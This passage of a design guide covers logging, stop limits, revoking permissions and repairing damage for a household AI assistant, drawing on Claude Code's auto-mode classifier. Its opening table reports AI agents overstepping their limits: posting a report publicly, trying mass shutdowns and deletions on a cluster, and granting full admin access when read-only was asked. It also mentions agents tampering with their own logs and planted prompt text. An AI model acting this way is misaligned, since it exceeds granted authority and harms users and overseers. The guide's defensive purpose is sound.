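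| What the agent attempted | What the log should record | Household counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| An upload to an internal drive failed, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site | The failed call, the file, and who can read each destination | The school's upload page fails, so the assistant tries to post the form on a public site |
| Late in a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a cluster, and queued deletions that would have stopped training on hundreds of processors | The number of targets, who created them, and any actions still waiting to run | The assistant starts deleting two thousand emails and schedules more deletions for the night |
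| Asked to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control | The user's exact words and everything the new role permits | Asked to show the accountant one folder, it shares the whole account |

In the billing case, a log that recorded only "access granted" would not show the problem, because granting access was the task. The log has to record the request next to the actual effect. It should also record each layer's decision, the rule or reason behind it, the model version, the source of any account number or address, and what the agent did next. For a confirmation, it should include the text the user saw and her answer.

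Anthropic chose to publish three successes, and a log of only blocked actions would have the same bias. To find misses, the designer needs a record of the actions that the checks allowed, and somebody has to read a sample of them. If the account holder reads 50 at random and finds nothing wrong, up to about 6% of allowed actions could still be wrong, so a sample of that size can reveal a serious fault but can't show that the system is safe.

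The number of blocks is also easy to misread. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a blocked action, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured in March, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless calls each would also include a block. Someone has to read the blocked actions to tell how many were dangerous.

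An agent must not be able to edit its own log. Anthropic says Claude Code's classifier blocks changes to the records of past sessions, but a model-based check can miss a change. Separate software should write the household assistant's log and store it where the assistant has no permission to change it. Dantuluri and Sundi also require that the log reveal tampering and that every privileged action be traceable, through any agents in between, to the person who granted the authority.

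Software should monitor the log for slow changes as well as single events. The running totals described earlier will catch a series of small payments. Other warning signs include a sudden rise in messages to new addresses, a growing share of blocked calls, and approvals that arrive faster than anyone could read the question. A weekly list of new payees, new recipients, deletions and blocks would be short enough for the account holder to read. Chrome's agent shows its steps while it works and lets the user pause or stop it at any time, but that only helps while she is watching.

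### When the agent should stop

According to Anthropic, Claude Code pauses auto mode after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and users can't change these limits. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. The session total resets only when it reaches twenty. In March, Anthropic described ending an unattended run at these limits, but Claude Code now lets it continue.

These limits rarely interrupt harmless work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before reaching 20 blocks. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

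Twenty is too many for dangerous actions. At the 17% miss rate for overeager actions, about four harmful calls would get through before the twentieth block, so the limit should depend on the harm at stake:

| Event | What the household assistant's software does |
|---|---|
| Three moderate actions blocked in a row | Ends the task and leaves a message |
| Two high-grade actions blocked in one task | Ends the task and alerts the account holder |
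| One severe action blocked because nobody authorised it | Suspends payments and outgoing messages, and alerts her at once |
| The log or a running total stops working | Stops every action that needs it |

After a severe block, one tap on "approve" shouldn't be enough to restart the assistant, since people approve readily. The assistant should restart in a new session, because any planted text is still in the old prompt. Someone should also check its saved notes, where the same text could have survived.

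### Withdrawing access and repairing the damage

Stopping the model doesn't cancel what it has already set up. An email filter keeps forwarding messages, a scheduled payment still goes out, and another agent may still hold a signed mandate. The account holder therefore needs to withdraw access at the bank, the wallet and the email provider, as well as in the assistant's own settings. She should be able to do this from her phone without the assistant's help.

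When one agent has delegated work to another, withdrawing the original permission should also cancel every permission derived from it. Dantuluri and Sundi built a system that does this. In their tests, it refused a permission after they had revoked the one it was derived from, and it resisted ten other direct attacks on its design. These results show that the method can work, but they don't replace an outside test, because Dantuluri and Sundi were testing their own system. Short-lived permissions limit the damage if a cancellation doesn't reach every tool.

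A designer should test withdrawing a permission in the middle of a task. The next tool call that needs the permission should fail, and so should such a call from a reopened session. A test using only new sessions would miss the fault that Michael and Roesner found in Claude Cowork.

The user should withdraw the agent's access before repairing the harm, because the agent could otherwise repeat it. The log should include the deadline for reversing each action so that she can start with the most urgent. If the assistant has bought a gift card, ordered a refrigerator and deleted a folder of photographs, she should contact the gift card company within minutes. She can cancel the refrigerator later if the shop accepts cancellations for 24 hours, and restore the photographs after that if the deleted-items folder keeps them for a month. She should also report a suspected fraud to her payment provider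 promptly, since a delay can weaken her claim to a refund.

Designers should rehearse these repairs before anyone depends on them. They can return a real purchase, restore a deleted folder and measure how much money and time each takes. If the shop refuses the return or the backup is empty, designers should give the action a higher grade. A disclosure can't be reversed, so the best response is to change any exposed passwords and tell the people affected.

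After an incident, the designer should turn the log entry into a new test case, pair it with a similar but harmless one, and rerun the whole set. A fix for one theft may block ordinary payments or weaken another check, and the old cases will show whether it has.
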